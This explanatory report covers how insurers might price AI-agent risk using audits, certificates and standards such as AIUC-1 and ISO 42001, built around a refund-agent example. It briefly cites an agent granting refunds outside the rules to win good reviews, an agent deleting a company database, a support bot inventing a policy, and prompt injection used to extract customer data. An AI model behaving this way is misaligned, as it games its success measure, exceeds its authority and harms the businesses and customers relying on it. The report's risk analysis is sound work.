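# Certification, evaluation and audit of AI agents as inputs to insurance pricing

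## What does an insurer need to know to price the risk of an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and takes actions through tools, such as a payment system or a customer database, with little or no human approval of each step. The companies that build agents (vendors) and the companies that use them (deployers) can lose money when an agent acts wrongly, and many want insurance against such losses. In most lines of business, insurers start from years of past claims when setting prices. Agents have almost no claims record, so insurers, brokers and a growing auditing industry have proposed using published standards, audits, certificates and technical tests as evidence instead.

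A customer-service agent that can issue refunds is a good running example because its failures are easy to picture. Such agents are already on sale, as PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reported on 1 December. A shop connects the agent to its order records and payment system. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, decides whether the shop's policy allows a refund and, if it does, pays the customer.

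An agent can cost the shop money by making a false promise. In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after a grandmother's death, to apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy ruled out applications after travel. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal disagreed and ordered it to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. That chatbot only answered questions, but an agent with a refund tool could also have paid the refund it promised. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law journal article, argues that such cases already fall under the doctrine of apparent authority, which requires a business to honour what its representative seems entitled to promise.

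A false statement can also cause losses without a lawsuit. Fortune reported that the support system of Cursor, a coding tool, invented a login policy and explained it to users under the name "Sam", which led to a wave of cancellations. Whether an insurer would cover that lost business depends on the wording of the insurance policy.

The agent can also leak data. It needs customer records to do its job, and it reads whatever a stranger types. An attacker can hide instructions in a message (a prompt injection) to make the agent reveal another customer's details, and the shop then has to pay for investigators, lawyers and perhaps a fine. Another risk is that the agent makes unauthorised payments. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* mentions a customer-service system that granted refunds outside the rules to win positive reviews. This source is weak because it summarises a CNBC report second-hand,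 but the behaviour is plausible, since refunds are a quick way to get good reviews if those count as success.

### From losses to a premium

Insurers estimate such losses from three quantities. *Exposure* is the amount of insured activity, here the number of conversations in a year. *Frequency* is the expected number of loss events per unit of exposure, and *severity* is the cost of an event. Their product is the *expected loss*, the average yearly cost that the premium must cover. The insurer then adds a *loading* for expenses, profit, uncertainty and the capital it must hold against bad years.

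Suppose the refund agent handles a million conversations a year, and in that time makes 100 false promises at $200 each, makes 40 unauthorised payments at $500 each, and has a one-in-ten chance of a data leak costing $600,000. These figures are invented, but the sum is the one an insurer would do:

To price the risk of an AI agent, an insurer needs to know how many losses of each kind to expect and how large they are on average. If an agent is expected to cause 100 losses averaging 200 dollars and 40 averaging 500 dollars, and has a 10% chance of causing one loss of 600,000 dollars, the expected loss is 100,000 dollars. Adding a loading of 50,000 dollars gives a premium of 150,000 dollars.

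The leak accounts for 60 percent of the expected loss but has only a one in ten chance of happening each year. If the true chance were one in two, the expected loss would be $340,000, and the insurer would have little reason to suspect this after a year without a leak.

The insurer also pays less than the shop loses. The *claimable loss* is what remains after applying the policy's conditions, its limit and its *deductible*, the amount the policyholder bears on each loss. With a deductible of $1,000, the insurer in this example would pay for the leak but for none of the small errors. Air Canada would have paid the C$812.02 itself. But if a chatbot gives the same wrong answer to ten thousand customers, at C$650.88 each, the damages come to C$6.5 million, and the insurer's payment depends largely on whether the contract treats them as one loss or ten thousand.

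### Why past claims are of so little help

An insurer would normally estimate those numbers from its own claim records, but systematic claim histories for agent insurance do not yet exist, according to *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026). The paper, which proposes pricing cover from an agent's action log (the record of its tool calls and messages), therefore sets the cost of each kind of loss by scenario. It uses cyber claims, software post-mortems and collections of AI incidents only to check that the assumed costs are of a sensible size, not to estimate how often agents fail.

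In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals reported that their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). An insurer cannot calculate how often agents cause losses from such a survey, because it covers AI in general and does not relate the losses to the number of agents at work or the number of conversations they handled.

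*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) gives the fullest account of what insurers could use in place of claims data. Its authors have a stake in its conclusions. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents and writes AIUC-1, one of the standards the report compares. The title page lists four people from AIUC, including Trout and the co-founders Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, but the disclaimer counts only three employees. Other authors work for insurers (QBE, Generali), brokers (Aon, Tysers), AI developers (Anthropic, OpenAI), universities and research groups. The report states that authorship does not mean endorsement of everything in it.

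AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, offering standards, audits and liability cover together (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). Kvist compared agents that pass the AIUC-1 audit to cars with airbags, whose owners get better insurance terms.

Trout and colleagues give four reasons for the shortage of claims, none of which depends on what AIUC sells. Most agent losses now fall under older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, so an insurer may pay for one without recording it as an agent loss. Many lawsuits end in private settlements, often years after the event. Agents also tend to produce plausible wrong answers while monitoring systems show no fault. Public incident databases rarely give a cost in dollars.

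Agents are changing too quickly for time to solve much of this problem. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task an agent can complete unaided doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold over a twelve-month policy. Deployers give agents bigger jobs as the models improve, so a claim from two years ago may involve a system that no one still runs, doing work that no one would now insure separately.

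An insurer relying on claims from 2023 might expect too many losses for a given amount of usage and far too small a worst case. By AIUC's own analysis of public data, AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew about 350 percent a year, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80 percent over the period. AIUC concedes that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions. Over the same years, the largest claims seem to have grown. Air Canada's case was worth a few hundred dollars, whereas Rosanes notes that Wolf River Electric, an American solar installer, has sued Google for at least $110 million over false statements in its AI search summaries. The search feature is not an agent, however, and the $110 million is only the amount demanded.

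Severity is easier to estimate than frequency. A leaked customer file costs about the same to clean up whether a clerk or an agent leaked it, and insurers have decades of claims involving clerks. Trout and colleagues make the same point about copyright infringement and bad financial advice. But past insurance claims don't show how often a particular agent will do these things.

### The same model in different jobs

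Even a good industry-wide average would not be enough to price one agent. ICAEW, the English and Welsh accountancy body, reports that car-rental software company PocketOS used a Cursor coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude models, for system support, and that an agent deleted the company's database in nine seconds. A shop could build its refund agent on the same model. That agent could not delete the shop's database if its developers never gave it a tool to do so, but it would handle requests from thousands of strangers a day, some of whom would seek refunds they are not owed.

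The underwriter, the person or firm that decides whether to insure a risk and on what terms, has to ask about the agent's job as well as the model. Trout and colleagues would ask whether the agent faces customers or works internally, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how open-ended the task is, how much a human checks, and whether whoever is in charge understands the safeguards. They also mention the "rule of two", a rule of thumb that an agent should have permission for at most two of three things: processing untrusted input, reading private data, and communicating externally or making material internal changes. A refund agent does all three by design, because it reads customers' messages, opens their accounts and moves money. An underwriter would want to know what safeguards the shop has put in place to offset the extra risk.

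Human approval is the obvious safeguard, but it may be becoming less effective. A person who approves four hundred refunds an hour cannot check each one carefully. *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports a warning from Lockton, another broker, that autonomous transactions could lead insurers to underwrite and price differently as human safeguards weaken.

### Adverse selection and moral hazard

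The shop knows things about its agent that the insurer does not. Suppose two shops use the same agent and have the same number of conversations. One caps automatic refunds at $100 and sends larger requests to an employee, while the other lets the agent refund any amount. Their expected losses are $40,000 and $160,000, respectively. An insurer that cannot tell them apart must charge each at least the average, $100,000. The careful shop might pay somewhat more than $40,000 for certainty, but it is unlikely to pay $100,000, so it doesn't buy. The careless shop does, which leaves the insurer collecting $100,000 against an expected loss of $160,000, and it has to raise its price. This is *adverse selection*, in which riskier customers are more eager to buy insurance when the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones.

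It is hard to measure how poorly informed insurers are. Trout and colleagues compare two surveys. In one, nearly half of the underwriters surveyed in the Lloyd's of London market thought that their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In the other, by Deloitte, one in five businesses reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues see a serious disconnect between these results. They may be right, but the two groups answered different questions, and a firm can manage AI risk adequately without having a mature model for governing agents.

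*Moral hazard* arises after the policy is sold. Once insured, the careful shop may find that its customers dislike waiting for an employee, and raise the cap from $100 to $1,000. This may take only a minute on a settings page, while changing the risk this much would take a project with most software. An insurer that inspected the agent before the change will not know about it. A deductible helps because the shop then pays part of every loss.

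Price could also help if it changed with behaviour. Drawing on the record of cyber insurance, the scholars Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to have great difficulty pricing the risk of any one AI company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which concerns the developers of the most advanced models rather than shops, accepts that an insurer unable to price this risk loses a critical tool against moral hazard. But it argues that a crude price still affects how much of the risky activity a company takes on, even if it does little to make the company more careful. It adds that insurers can require certain precautions, as cyber insurers came to require multi-factor authentication. For the shop using the refund agent, a flat price per conversation is a reason to run fewer conversations but not to make each one safer.

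### Who checks what

A certificate is meant to help an insurer distinguish careful shops from careless ones. It can do so only if a careless shop can't get one without becoming careful, and that depends on what the certificate is based on. Sellers often use the terms "certification", "evaluation" and "audit" loosely. The table lists the question each is used to answer about the refund agent.

| Term | Question it answers | Who does the work |
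|---|---|---|
| Standard | What must the vendor or deployer have in place? | A standards body, public or private |
| Framework | How should an organisation go about managing the risk? | Often a government agency; there is no pass or fail |
| Audit | Does the evidence show that the requirements are met? | An auditor from outside the team responsible |
| Certification | Will a third party formally state that this product or organisation meets the standard? | A certifier, sometimes the same firm as the auditor |
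| Accreditation | Is the auditor or certifier competent to judge? | An accreditation body |
| Performance evaluation | How often does the agent pay a wrong refund in ordinary use? | An evaluation laboratory, the vendor or the insurer |
| Red teaming | How bad can it get when someone tries to make the agent fail? | Specialist testers, inside or outside the vendor |

Trout and colleagues admit that the line between a standard and a framework is very blurry in practice. The difference between an audit and a technical test matters more for pricing. An auditor can confirm that the shop has a refund cap, a log and a named person in charge, but only a test shows how often customers persuade the agent to exceed the cap.

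An underwriter, rather than any of these people, sets the premium after weighing the shop's evidence, which the broker collects and takes to the market. The underwriter may work for the insurer or for a *managing general agent*, a firm that designs and underwrites policies for insurers, while the insurers carry most or all of the risk. Underwriters have traditionally relied on a questionnaire, which applicants often fill in incorrectly, by mistake or on purpose.

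Trout and colleagues want to replace much of that questionnaire with test results. Performance evaluations would substitute for the missing frequencies, red teaming would indicate how severe a loss could plausibly be, and certification against a good standard would routinely produce both sets of results. They say that even where claims data exist, tests have the advantage of examining the particular agent rather than the average one, and of examining it as it is now. They also argue that insurers will push testers to be accurate, because an insurer pays when a bad agent passes. When one company sells both the certificate and the policy, the strength of that argument depends on how much of each claim the company pays itself.

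An insurer needs to know whether a certificate or test score helps predict future losses among agents that look alike on the application form. Tests count failures, which may not match the losses an insurer pays for. An agent might fail often in ways that cost nothing, or pass every test and then cause a loss in a situation the testers didn't anticipate. The businesses that seek certificates may also be the ones that were already careful, in which case an underwriter could perhaps have identified them by asking a few good questions.

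## What do the current standards for AI agents require?

The shop applying to insure its refund agent could base its evidence on any of four published documents. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, which is free guidance with a supplement on generative AI. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a long list of controls that supports a scheme called STAR for AI. The fourth, AIUC-1, is the only one that deals specifically with agents. Much of the published commentary on AIUC-1 comes from companies that sell audits, tests or compliance software.

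| Document | Issuer | Subject of the assessment | How prescriptive | Test required? | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standards bodies ISO and IEC | An organisation's system for managing AI | Fixes the processes; the organisation sets its own performance criteria | Yes, but the organisation designs it | First edition December 2023; ISO reviews its standards at least every five years |
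| NIST framework and generative AI profile | US government agency | None; organisations apply it voluntarily | Suggests actions | No | Framework January 2023, profile July 2024; formal review due by 2028 |
| AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance | An organisation's controls over its AI services | 247 control objectives, with steps for auditors | Yes, with no common pass mark | Version 1 July 2025, version 1.1 June 2026 |
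| AIUC-1 | AIUC, which also insures agents | A particular agent and the company behind it | 49 requirements in the January 2026 version, with lists of evidence | Yes, by outsiders at least every three months; no pass mark in the requirements | Quarterly |

### Rules for the organisation

ISO 42001 sets out requirements for "establishing, implementing, maintaining, and improving" an AI management system, according to 6clicks, which sells compliance software. A management system is the set of policies, roles and reviews a company uses to control its work. To conform, the shop must assess the risks of its AI, consider how the AI could affect people, run internal audits and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, and the shop writes a *statement of applicability* explaining which ones it has adopted and why it has left out the others.

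Under the standard, each company decides how well its AI system must perform. A shop that tolerates one wrong refund in every ten thousand conversations and a shop that tolerates one in every hundred could both hold the certificate, if they had reasons for their limits and followed their own procedures. The company also chooses which activities the certificate covers, so a vendor could certify its software development but leave out the team that configures refund agents for customers. An underwriter would have to read the scope statement to know what the certificate covers.

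Auditors who sell both certificates present ISO 42001 and AIUC-1 as complementary. Danny Manimbo of the audit firm Schellman contrasts AIUC-1's technical testing with ISO 42001's focus on risk management. Sensiba, another audit firm, describes AIUC-1 as a way to put ISO 42001 into practice. The distinction is fair, since a company can have a well-run management system and a poor agent, though both firms gain when a client buys two audits.

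The NIST framework is looser still. It groups its advice under four functions, which are *govern* (set policies and responsibilities), *map* (work out where the AI is used and whom it could harm), *measure* (test and monitor it) and *manage* (act on the results). The generative AI profile adds 12 risks that generative models create or worsen, and roughly 200 suggested actions, from which an organisation picks those that suit it. NIST issues no certificate, so a shop that describes itself as "aligned with NIST" is giving its own opinion, and an underwriter would need to ask which actions it took.

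### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is much more detailed. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 domains and comes with a 320-item questionnaire (Virtualization Review, 2026), while *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) had 243 objectives. In the Alliance's announcement, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, Bregkou (2026) describes the update as an expansion of the matrix's coverage. The package also includes tables that match its controls to AIUC-1, the NIST documents and the EU's AI Act, which should save a company from collecting the same evidence several times.

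Each objective is short, and the detail is in the instructions to auditors. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) cover companies that build applications on top of AI models, such as the vendor of the refund agent. The full text of one objective, AIS-11, is "Establish security boundaries for agents." The auditor verifies that the company has defined, documented and approved the agent's roles, the actions it may take and the software interfaces it can reach. For the refund agent, the list of permitted actions should show that it may issue refunds, but the company decides whether the cap is $100 or $10,000.

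Other objectives come closer to requiring measurement. AIS-05 requires a testing strategy with criteria for accepting new systems and versions. AIS-03 requires security metrics, and the guidelines suggest counting events such as rejected prompts and attempts to misuse plugins. Both could give an underwriter numbers, but each company defines its own measures. A high count of rejected prompts might also mean either a good filter or a lot of attackers. The matrix also requires independent assessments at least once a year, and the auditor checks that significant changes or new risks lead to new assessments. That could help with the moral hazard problem if the company counts a higher refund cap as a significant change.

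STAR for AI is the Alliance's scheme for showing this work to customers. According to Tripwire, which sells security software, companies first sign a pledge, then implement the matrix, then seek certification or attestation. Companies publish their results in a public registry, which also accepts ISO 42001 certificates. In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that companies already listed there could display an AIUC-1 mark. A listing can therefore be based on anything from a questionnaire the company filled in itself to an outside audit, and an underwriter needs to know which. The Alliance is not a neutral judge of AIUC-1, since its own press release lists it as a technical contributor to the standard.

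### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is the closest of the four to what an underwriter of agents would want because, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, it "evaluates specific agent deployments" as well as the responsible company's policies. The January 2026 version has 49 requirements in six domains, according to the copy in *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* from LatticeFlow AI, a company that sells AI evaluations.

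| Domain | Requirements | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 7 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another (A005) |
| B. Security | 9 | Detect prompt injection as it happens (B002) |
| C. Safety | 12 | Stop the agent from giving advice outside its job (C004) |
| D. Reliability | 4 | Block tool calls that exceed the agent's authority (D003) |
| E. Accountability | 15 | Keep a log of what the agent did (E015) |
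| F. Society | 2 | Prevent use of the agent in cyberattacks (F001) |

Adversis' unofficial guide, *Navigate 51 Requirements Across 6 Principles*, has two more requirements than LatticeFlow's copy of the standard. The numbering in LatticeFlow's copy skips E007 and E014, so AIUC has probably dropped or merged two requirements that the guide still includes.

The number of requirements in a domain is a poor guide to how much money is at stake. In the example from the previous section, false promises and unauthorised payments made up 40 percent of the refund agent's expected loss. The reliability domain deals with these most directly but has only four requirements, while accountability, which is largely about plans and records, has fifteen.

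Some requirements are mandatory and others optional. According to Aguardic, which sells software for complying with such rules, all seven data and privacy requirements are mandatory, while the security requirements are a mixture. Since the January revision, the requirements have also depended on what the agent can do, according to an unofficial wiki page, *AIUC-1*. An agent that only handles text should not need voice controls, for instance. This is sensible, but two agents with the same certificate may have met different requirements, so an underwriter would need the list for each.

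The requirements themselves are brief, so the evidence behind them matters more. AIUC publishes a list of acceptable evidence for each one. AERF (2026), an open-source project, paraphrases the items on logging and tool calls as they stood in May. It promotes its own log format as a way to satisfy them, and it gets AIUC's name wrong, so its account needs some caution. Four examples show what a vendor has to produce:

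- **Restrict unsafe tool calls (D003).** The vendor needs safeguards that stop the agent from taking unauthorised actions, reaching restricted information or making decisions beyond its scope. Part of the evidence is a log of every tool call, with the tool's name and version, the inputs and the time. An auditor looking at the refund agent could search the log for payments above the cap.
- **Third-party testing of tool calls (D004).** Qualified outsiders must test the same behaviour at least every three months. Here the evidence is a test report.
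- **Prevent unauthorised agent actions (B006).** The vendor must limit the agent's access to what its job requires. The evidence includes records of the services the agent called and its attempts to gain access, in enough detail to reveal when it crossed a boundary. This overlaps with D003, and a refund cap enforced by the payment system could count towards both.
- **Log model activity (E015).** The logs must allow someone to reconstruct each action. For agents, they also cover authorisations and any work that one agent handed to another. A further item calls for protection against tampering.

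In AERF, for example, the software signs each record cryptographically and links it to the one before, so that tampering can be detected. In the project's demonstration, changing one character of an insurance claim number makes the check fail. The project acknowledges that this does not stop a vendor from signing a false record. An insurer investigating a claim could be fairly sure that nobody had edited the log afterwards, but would still depend on the vendor's system having recorded events accurately.

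AIUC-1 differs from the other three documents mainly in requiring outside testing. In LatticeFlow's copy of the standard, outsiders must test resistance to attack. They must also test harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, customer-defined risks, hallucinations and tool calls every three months. *What is AIUC-1*, by the compliance consultancy CompliancePoint, gives the same interval for the safety and hallucination tests. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, which sells security tests for AI, points out that documentation alone cannot satisfy the security, safety and reliability domains.

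None of these requirements sets the number of tests to run or the failure rate at which an agent should lose its certificate. The software company UiPath's agent went through more than 2,000 scenarios, while KPMG (2026), announcing its certification jointly with AIUC, reported more than 900 tests of its aIQ Capture platform. KPMG's announcement lists several subjects of testing, including hallucinations and prompt injection, but gives no failure rates, so an underwriter can't tell from it how many tests the platform failed.

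### One invented answer under four documents

Suppose the refund agent tells a customer that they have 90 days to return a coat when the shop's limit is 30. The customer relies on this, the shop refuses the refund, and a tribunal holds the shop liable, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Each of the four documents applies in some way, but they would give the underwriter very different evidence.

Control A.6.2.4 of ISO 42001 covers verification and validation. It requires the organisation to define and document how it checks the AI system and to specify criteria for using those checks. The accompanying guidance mentions acceptable error rates but lets the organisation choose them. One shop could test its agent on 500 questions about returns and require 99 percent correct answers before launch, while another could have two employees try it for an afternoon. An auditor might object that the second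 test was inadequate for the risk, but the standard sets no figure that would resolve the disagreement.

NIST calls the problem *confabulation*, meaning confidently stated false content. The generative AI profile treats it as a natural result of how these models work, since they produce likely sequences of words, which may or may not be true. Its suggestions include checking the sources a system cites, both before launch and in use, and not judging the system's abilities from a few anecdotes. The two employees' afternoon of testing would go against that advice, but the shop would face no consequence.

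The control number for output validation in the AI Controls Matrix depends on the version. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AICM v1 / Coverage Analysis* lists it as AIS-09, but in version 1.1, AIS-09 is input validation and output validation is AIS-10. If an underwriter asks whether an applicant meets AIS-09 without naming a version, the answer may be about input validation when the underwriter meant output validation, or the reverse.

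AIS-10 requires the company to check outputs against "adversarial patterns, failure patterns and unwanted behaviour", following its own policies and the law. A false returns policy could count as a failure pattern, but the auditor's instructions concentrate on outputs that carry malicious code, agents that take harmful actions on their own, and outputs that an attacker has manipulated. The auditor looks for technical checks, regular red teaming, and metrics for "unsafe and adversarial" outputs. A polite answer that gives the wrong number of days for returns looks harmless and could get past all of these measures. The vendor would have to choose to count invented policies as failures.

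AIUC-1 deals most directly with invented answers. D001 requires safeguards to detect and prevent hallucinated or incorrect outputs, D002 requires outside tests for such outputs at least every three months, and E003 requires a plan for hallucinations that cost customers substantial sums. The plan must name the people responsible and explain how the company will remedy the harm, with help from lawyers, public relations advisers and insurers where needed.

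One piece of evidence for D001 is "code or configuration showing groundedness validation", as quoted by Prediction Guard, which sells software for this. A groundedness check compares the agent's draft answer with a trusted source, such as the shop's returns policy, before the customer sees it. If the draft promises 90 days for returns and the policy allows 30, the software should block or correct it. Prediction Guard describes the check as probabilistic, so it will miss some errors. It also can't help if the trusted source is out of date.

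The number of errors the check misses makes a large difference to the insurer. Suppose the agent handles a million conversations a year and drafts a false promise in one of every thousand, or 1,000 a year. A check that catches 90 percent of them leaves 100, the figure in the previous section's example, which cost $20,000. A check that catches half leaves 500, which cost $100,000. The vendor could submit the same kind of code as evidence for either check. The tests under D002 should reveal the difference, but only if the underwriter sees the failure rate and the tests resemble real customers' questions.

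### Revisions during 2026

AIUC revises its standard every quarter, which is unusually fast. The January 2026 revision changed 26 requirements, around half of them, and labelled evidence as legal, technical, operational or third-party. It also added controls for agents that speak. The April revision focused on the protocols that connect agents to tools and on establishing an agent's identity, and the July revision focused on coding agents.

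By May, the evidence described in AERF's summary had become more specific. Tool-call logs were to identify the server behind each tool under the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to other software, and agents were to sign their messages to tools and to one another. These signatures could help establish whether the refund agent or an impostor sent a payment order.

These changes keep the standard close to the technology, but they make certificates harder to compare. A certificate is valid for 12 months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a certified company that sells a customer-service agent. AIUC would normally revise the standard four times in that period, so two refund agents certified in December 2025 and February 2026 may have met noticeably different requirements under the same name. An insurer that wants to learn whether certified agents cause fewer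 losses should therefore record the version of the standard with each policy. Otherwise, it could average the results of several different standards.

ISO 42001, by contrast, has not changed since 2023. This makes it easier to study over several years, but ISO published it before agents that make payments were common. Its requirements are general enough that it can still apply to these agents, but for the same reason the certificate gives an underwriter little information about refunds.

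### Other requirements that reach agents

HITRUST, an American organisation that sells security certifications and is best known in healthcare, offers one for AI systems. The topics it lists include logging, monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs, keeping an inventory of AI systems, and updating incident response plans. This certification could be useful evidence about the refund agent's risk of leaking data, but a secure agent can still misstate the returns policy.

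Many software vendors already have a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines a company's controls over security and related matters. In October 2026, the AICPA, the American accountants' body behind SOC 2, joined AIUC to offer a package that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organisations, which sell the package, call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The combination makes sense for an underwriter because a leak can start in the agent or in the ordinary database behind it.

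In February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also launched an initiative on agent standards, whose subjects include security, identity and interoperability. It started by gathering comments from industry, which may lead to requirements later but gives auditors nothing to check.

The EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for "high-risk" systems, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support them. The duties start in December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Providers will have to keep logs, allow for human oversight, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions for use. An ordinary refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, but an agent that screens loan applicants probably would. Its insurer could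 then use the stated accuracy as a starting point for pricing.

### What an underwriter can use

Most requirements don't produce a number that an underwriter could use to estimate frequency or severity. The January 2026 version of AIUC-1 contains more testing than the other documents, but only seven of its 49 requirements call for tests, which could yield a number. Another 27 call for safeguards that the company either has or lacks, and the remaining 15 call for a policy, a plan or some other record. A few requirements are hard to classify, such as the one to control the release of technical details, but classifying them differently would not change these counts much.

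Outsiders run six of the seven tests, and the company runs the other itself before launch. To use a result in a price, the underwriter would need the number of attempts, the number of failures, what counted as a failure and which version of the agent the testers examined. A statement that the agent "passed third-party testing" gives none of this information. Results from the other schemes have a similar weakness because each company will have chosen its own definitions, even if a company using ISO 42001 has measured its agent's error rate carefully or one using the AI Controls Matrix tracks unsafe outputs every day. The underwriter can use such figures more easily to follow one agent over time than to compare two agents.

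A yes-or-no requirement is most useful when the safeguard puts a firm limit on the loss. If the payment system rejects any refund above $100, the 40 unauthorised payments in the earlier example cost at most $4,000 instead of $20,000, provided that nobody can avoid the cap by splitting one refund into several. The underwriter can calculate this without knowing how often the agent makes mistakes. Knowing that the agent has a hallucination filter is much less useful, because the reduction in losses depends on how many false promises the filter catches. AIUC-1 counts both the cap and the filter as safeguards, and a certificate that reports only that the agent met D001 and D003 would give them equal weight.

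Some requirements produce only a document, such as the acceptable-use policy, the list of places where the company processes data and the three plans for dealing with failures. A particular discount would be hard to justify for any of them, but some could still save the insurer money after something goes wrong. A company with a rehearsed plan might switch off a faulty refund agent within an hour instead of leaving it running over a weekend, when it would handle more than 5,000 conversations at a rate of a million a year. A written plan doesn't show that anyone has rehearsed it, so it would help the underwriter to ask when the company last tried to switch the agent off and how long it took.

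## How are AI agents audited and certified, and how independent are the certifiers?

When a vendor seeks an AIUC-1 certificate for its refund agent, an audit firm examines the evidence and AIUC itself tests the agent. Most companies finish in four to eight weeks, according to Sigman (2026) of Schellman, the first firm AIUC authorised to carry out the audits. The vendor chooses the auditor and pays for the work, and AIUC can then sell the vendor insurance.

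### One certification, step by step

The parties first agree on the scope of the assessment. Sensiba, which also sells AIUC-1 audits, describes this step as defining the product or agent, identifying the people responsible for it and reviewing how the system is built. For the refund agent, a precise scope would list the version of the language model, the tools (looking up orders and paying refunds) and the data flows (customer records coming in, payment orders going out). Sigman writes that a company with several agents usually starts with the riskiest, such as the one with the most autonomy or the most sensitive data.

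AIUC's staff then collect the vendor's policies, technical documents and test procedures, look for gaps, and help the vendor close them. For example, if the refund agent has no log of its tool calls, AIUC works with the vendor until it has one.

Next, AIUC runs the technical tests, which cover hallucinations, prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs. Mindgard says the library has more than 5,000 test scenarios, but this count includes many variants of the same attack, such as one instruction hidden in several languages. Human testers add multi-step attacks. An agent that fails can still earn the certificate if the vendor fixes the fault and the fix passes a retest. An underwriter should ask for the first set of results as well as the last, because the vendor may have blocked the specific attacks that worked without fixing the underlying weakness.

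In the final step, the audit firm reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent and the company meet the standard. AIUC issues the certificate, which lasts a year, and repeats the technical tests every quarter. The auditor returns for a full audit at the end of the year.

Mindgard found no published procedure for an agent that fails a quarterly test, and no stated grace period for repairs. An insurer that has given a discount for the certificate might not hear about a failed test until renewal, unless the policy obliges the vendor to report it.

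### The Lovable certificate

Lovable sells a service that builds software from a description typed into a chat window. Stan (2026) reported in August, in *Lovable's answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd's*, that about 80 percent of the people who build with it are not technical. Few of them could check the code, so an outside assessment should be worth more to them than to professional programmers.

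In May 2026, Lovable and AIUC published a joint white paper, *Setting the standard for agentic development* (Lovable, 2026), which introduced an extension of AIUC-1 for coding agents and announced an outside audit of Lovable that summer. On 22 July, Lovable (2026) announced that it had become the first coding-agent platform to earn the certificate. So AIUC had co-written a promotional paper with the applicant about ten weeks before certifying it. Standard-setters often work with early adopters, who know the product best, and nothing suggests that Lovable got an easier test. But AIUC had publicly announced the audit, so it would have been embarrassed if Lovable had failed.

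The public description of Lovable's AIUC-1 assessment is general. In *Lovable is now the first AI coding platform certified to AIUC-1*, Gustafsson (2026) writes for the company that it went through 75 agent risks and 51 requirements, that an accredited auditor reviewed everything, and that quarterly retests will follow. The July announcement lists some of the subjects covered, including the handling of passwords and keys, secure defaults for generated code, and running code in isolation. It does not name the auditor, the model version, the tools or the data flows, and it gives no test results. It refers readers to a white paper for how Lovable meets each requirement, but that paper came out in May, before the audit, so it cannot contain the results.

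An underwriter assessing Lovable would most want to know whether the certificate covers only the agent that writes the code or also the applications that customers publish with it. An insecure shop website built on Lovable could leak shoppers' data long after the agent finished writing it. Someone who sees the certificate on Lovable's site might assume that it covers such a website, but the announcement leaves this unclear.

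Stan also reports that customers who use a certified agent have insurance through Lloyd's, so that "certification and liability arrive together". This is probably overstated, because Mindgard describes the insurance as a separate product that a company may buy once it has a certificate, and Lovable's July announcement does not mention any cover. Customers can check whether they are covered by asking to see the policy.

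### What the certificate does not cover

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". The vendor therefore decides what counts as one agent, which agent to submit, and which tools, data flows and setting to include. For example, a vendor could submit a refund agent that only recommends refunds to an employee, and sell the same product with an option that lets the agent pay refunds itself. The version that pays refunds would carry the same name as the certified one but would not have been tested.

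The shop that buys the agent decides some things itself, such as the agent's instructions and refund cap. If that cap is higher than the one used in the vendor's assessment, the certificate is of little use for estimating the shop's largest losses.

The agent may also change after the tests. The company behind the language model may replace it with a newer version, or the vendor may rewrite the prompt to make the agent friendlier. Suppose the vendor rewrites the prompt the day after a quarterly test, and false promises rise from 100 to 1,000 per million conversations. The refund agent handles about 250,000 conversations before the next test, so it would make 250 false promises instead of 25. At $200 each, they would cost $50,000 instead of $5,000. Quarterly tests limit how long such a fault can go unnoticed, which an annual audit alone would not do, but an insurer would still pay for three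 months of false promises.

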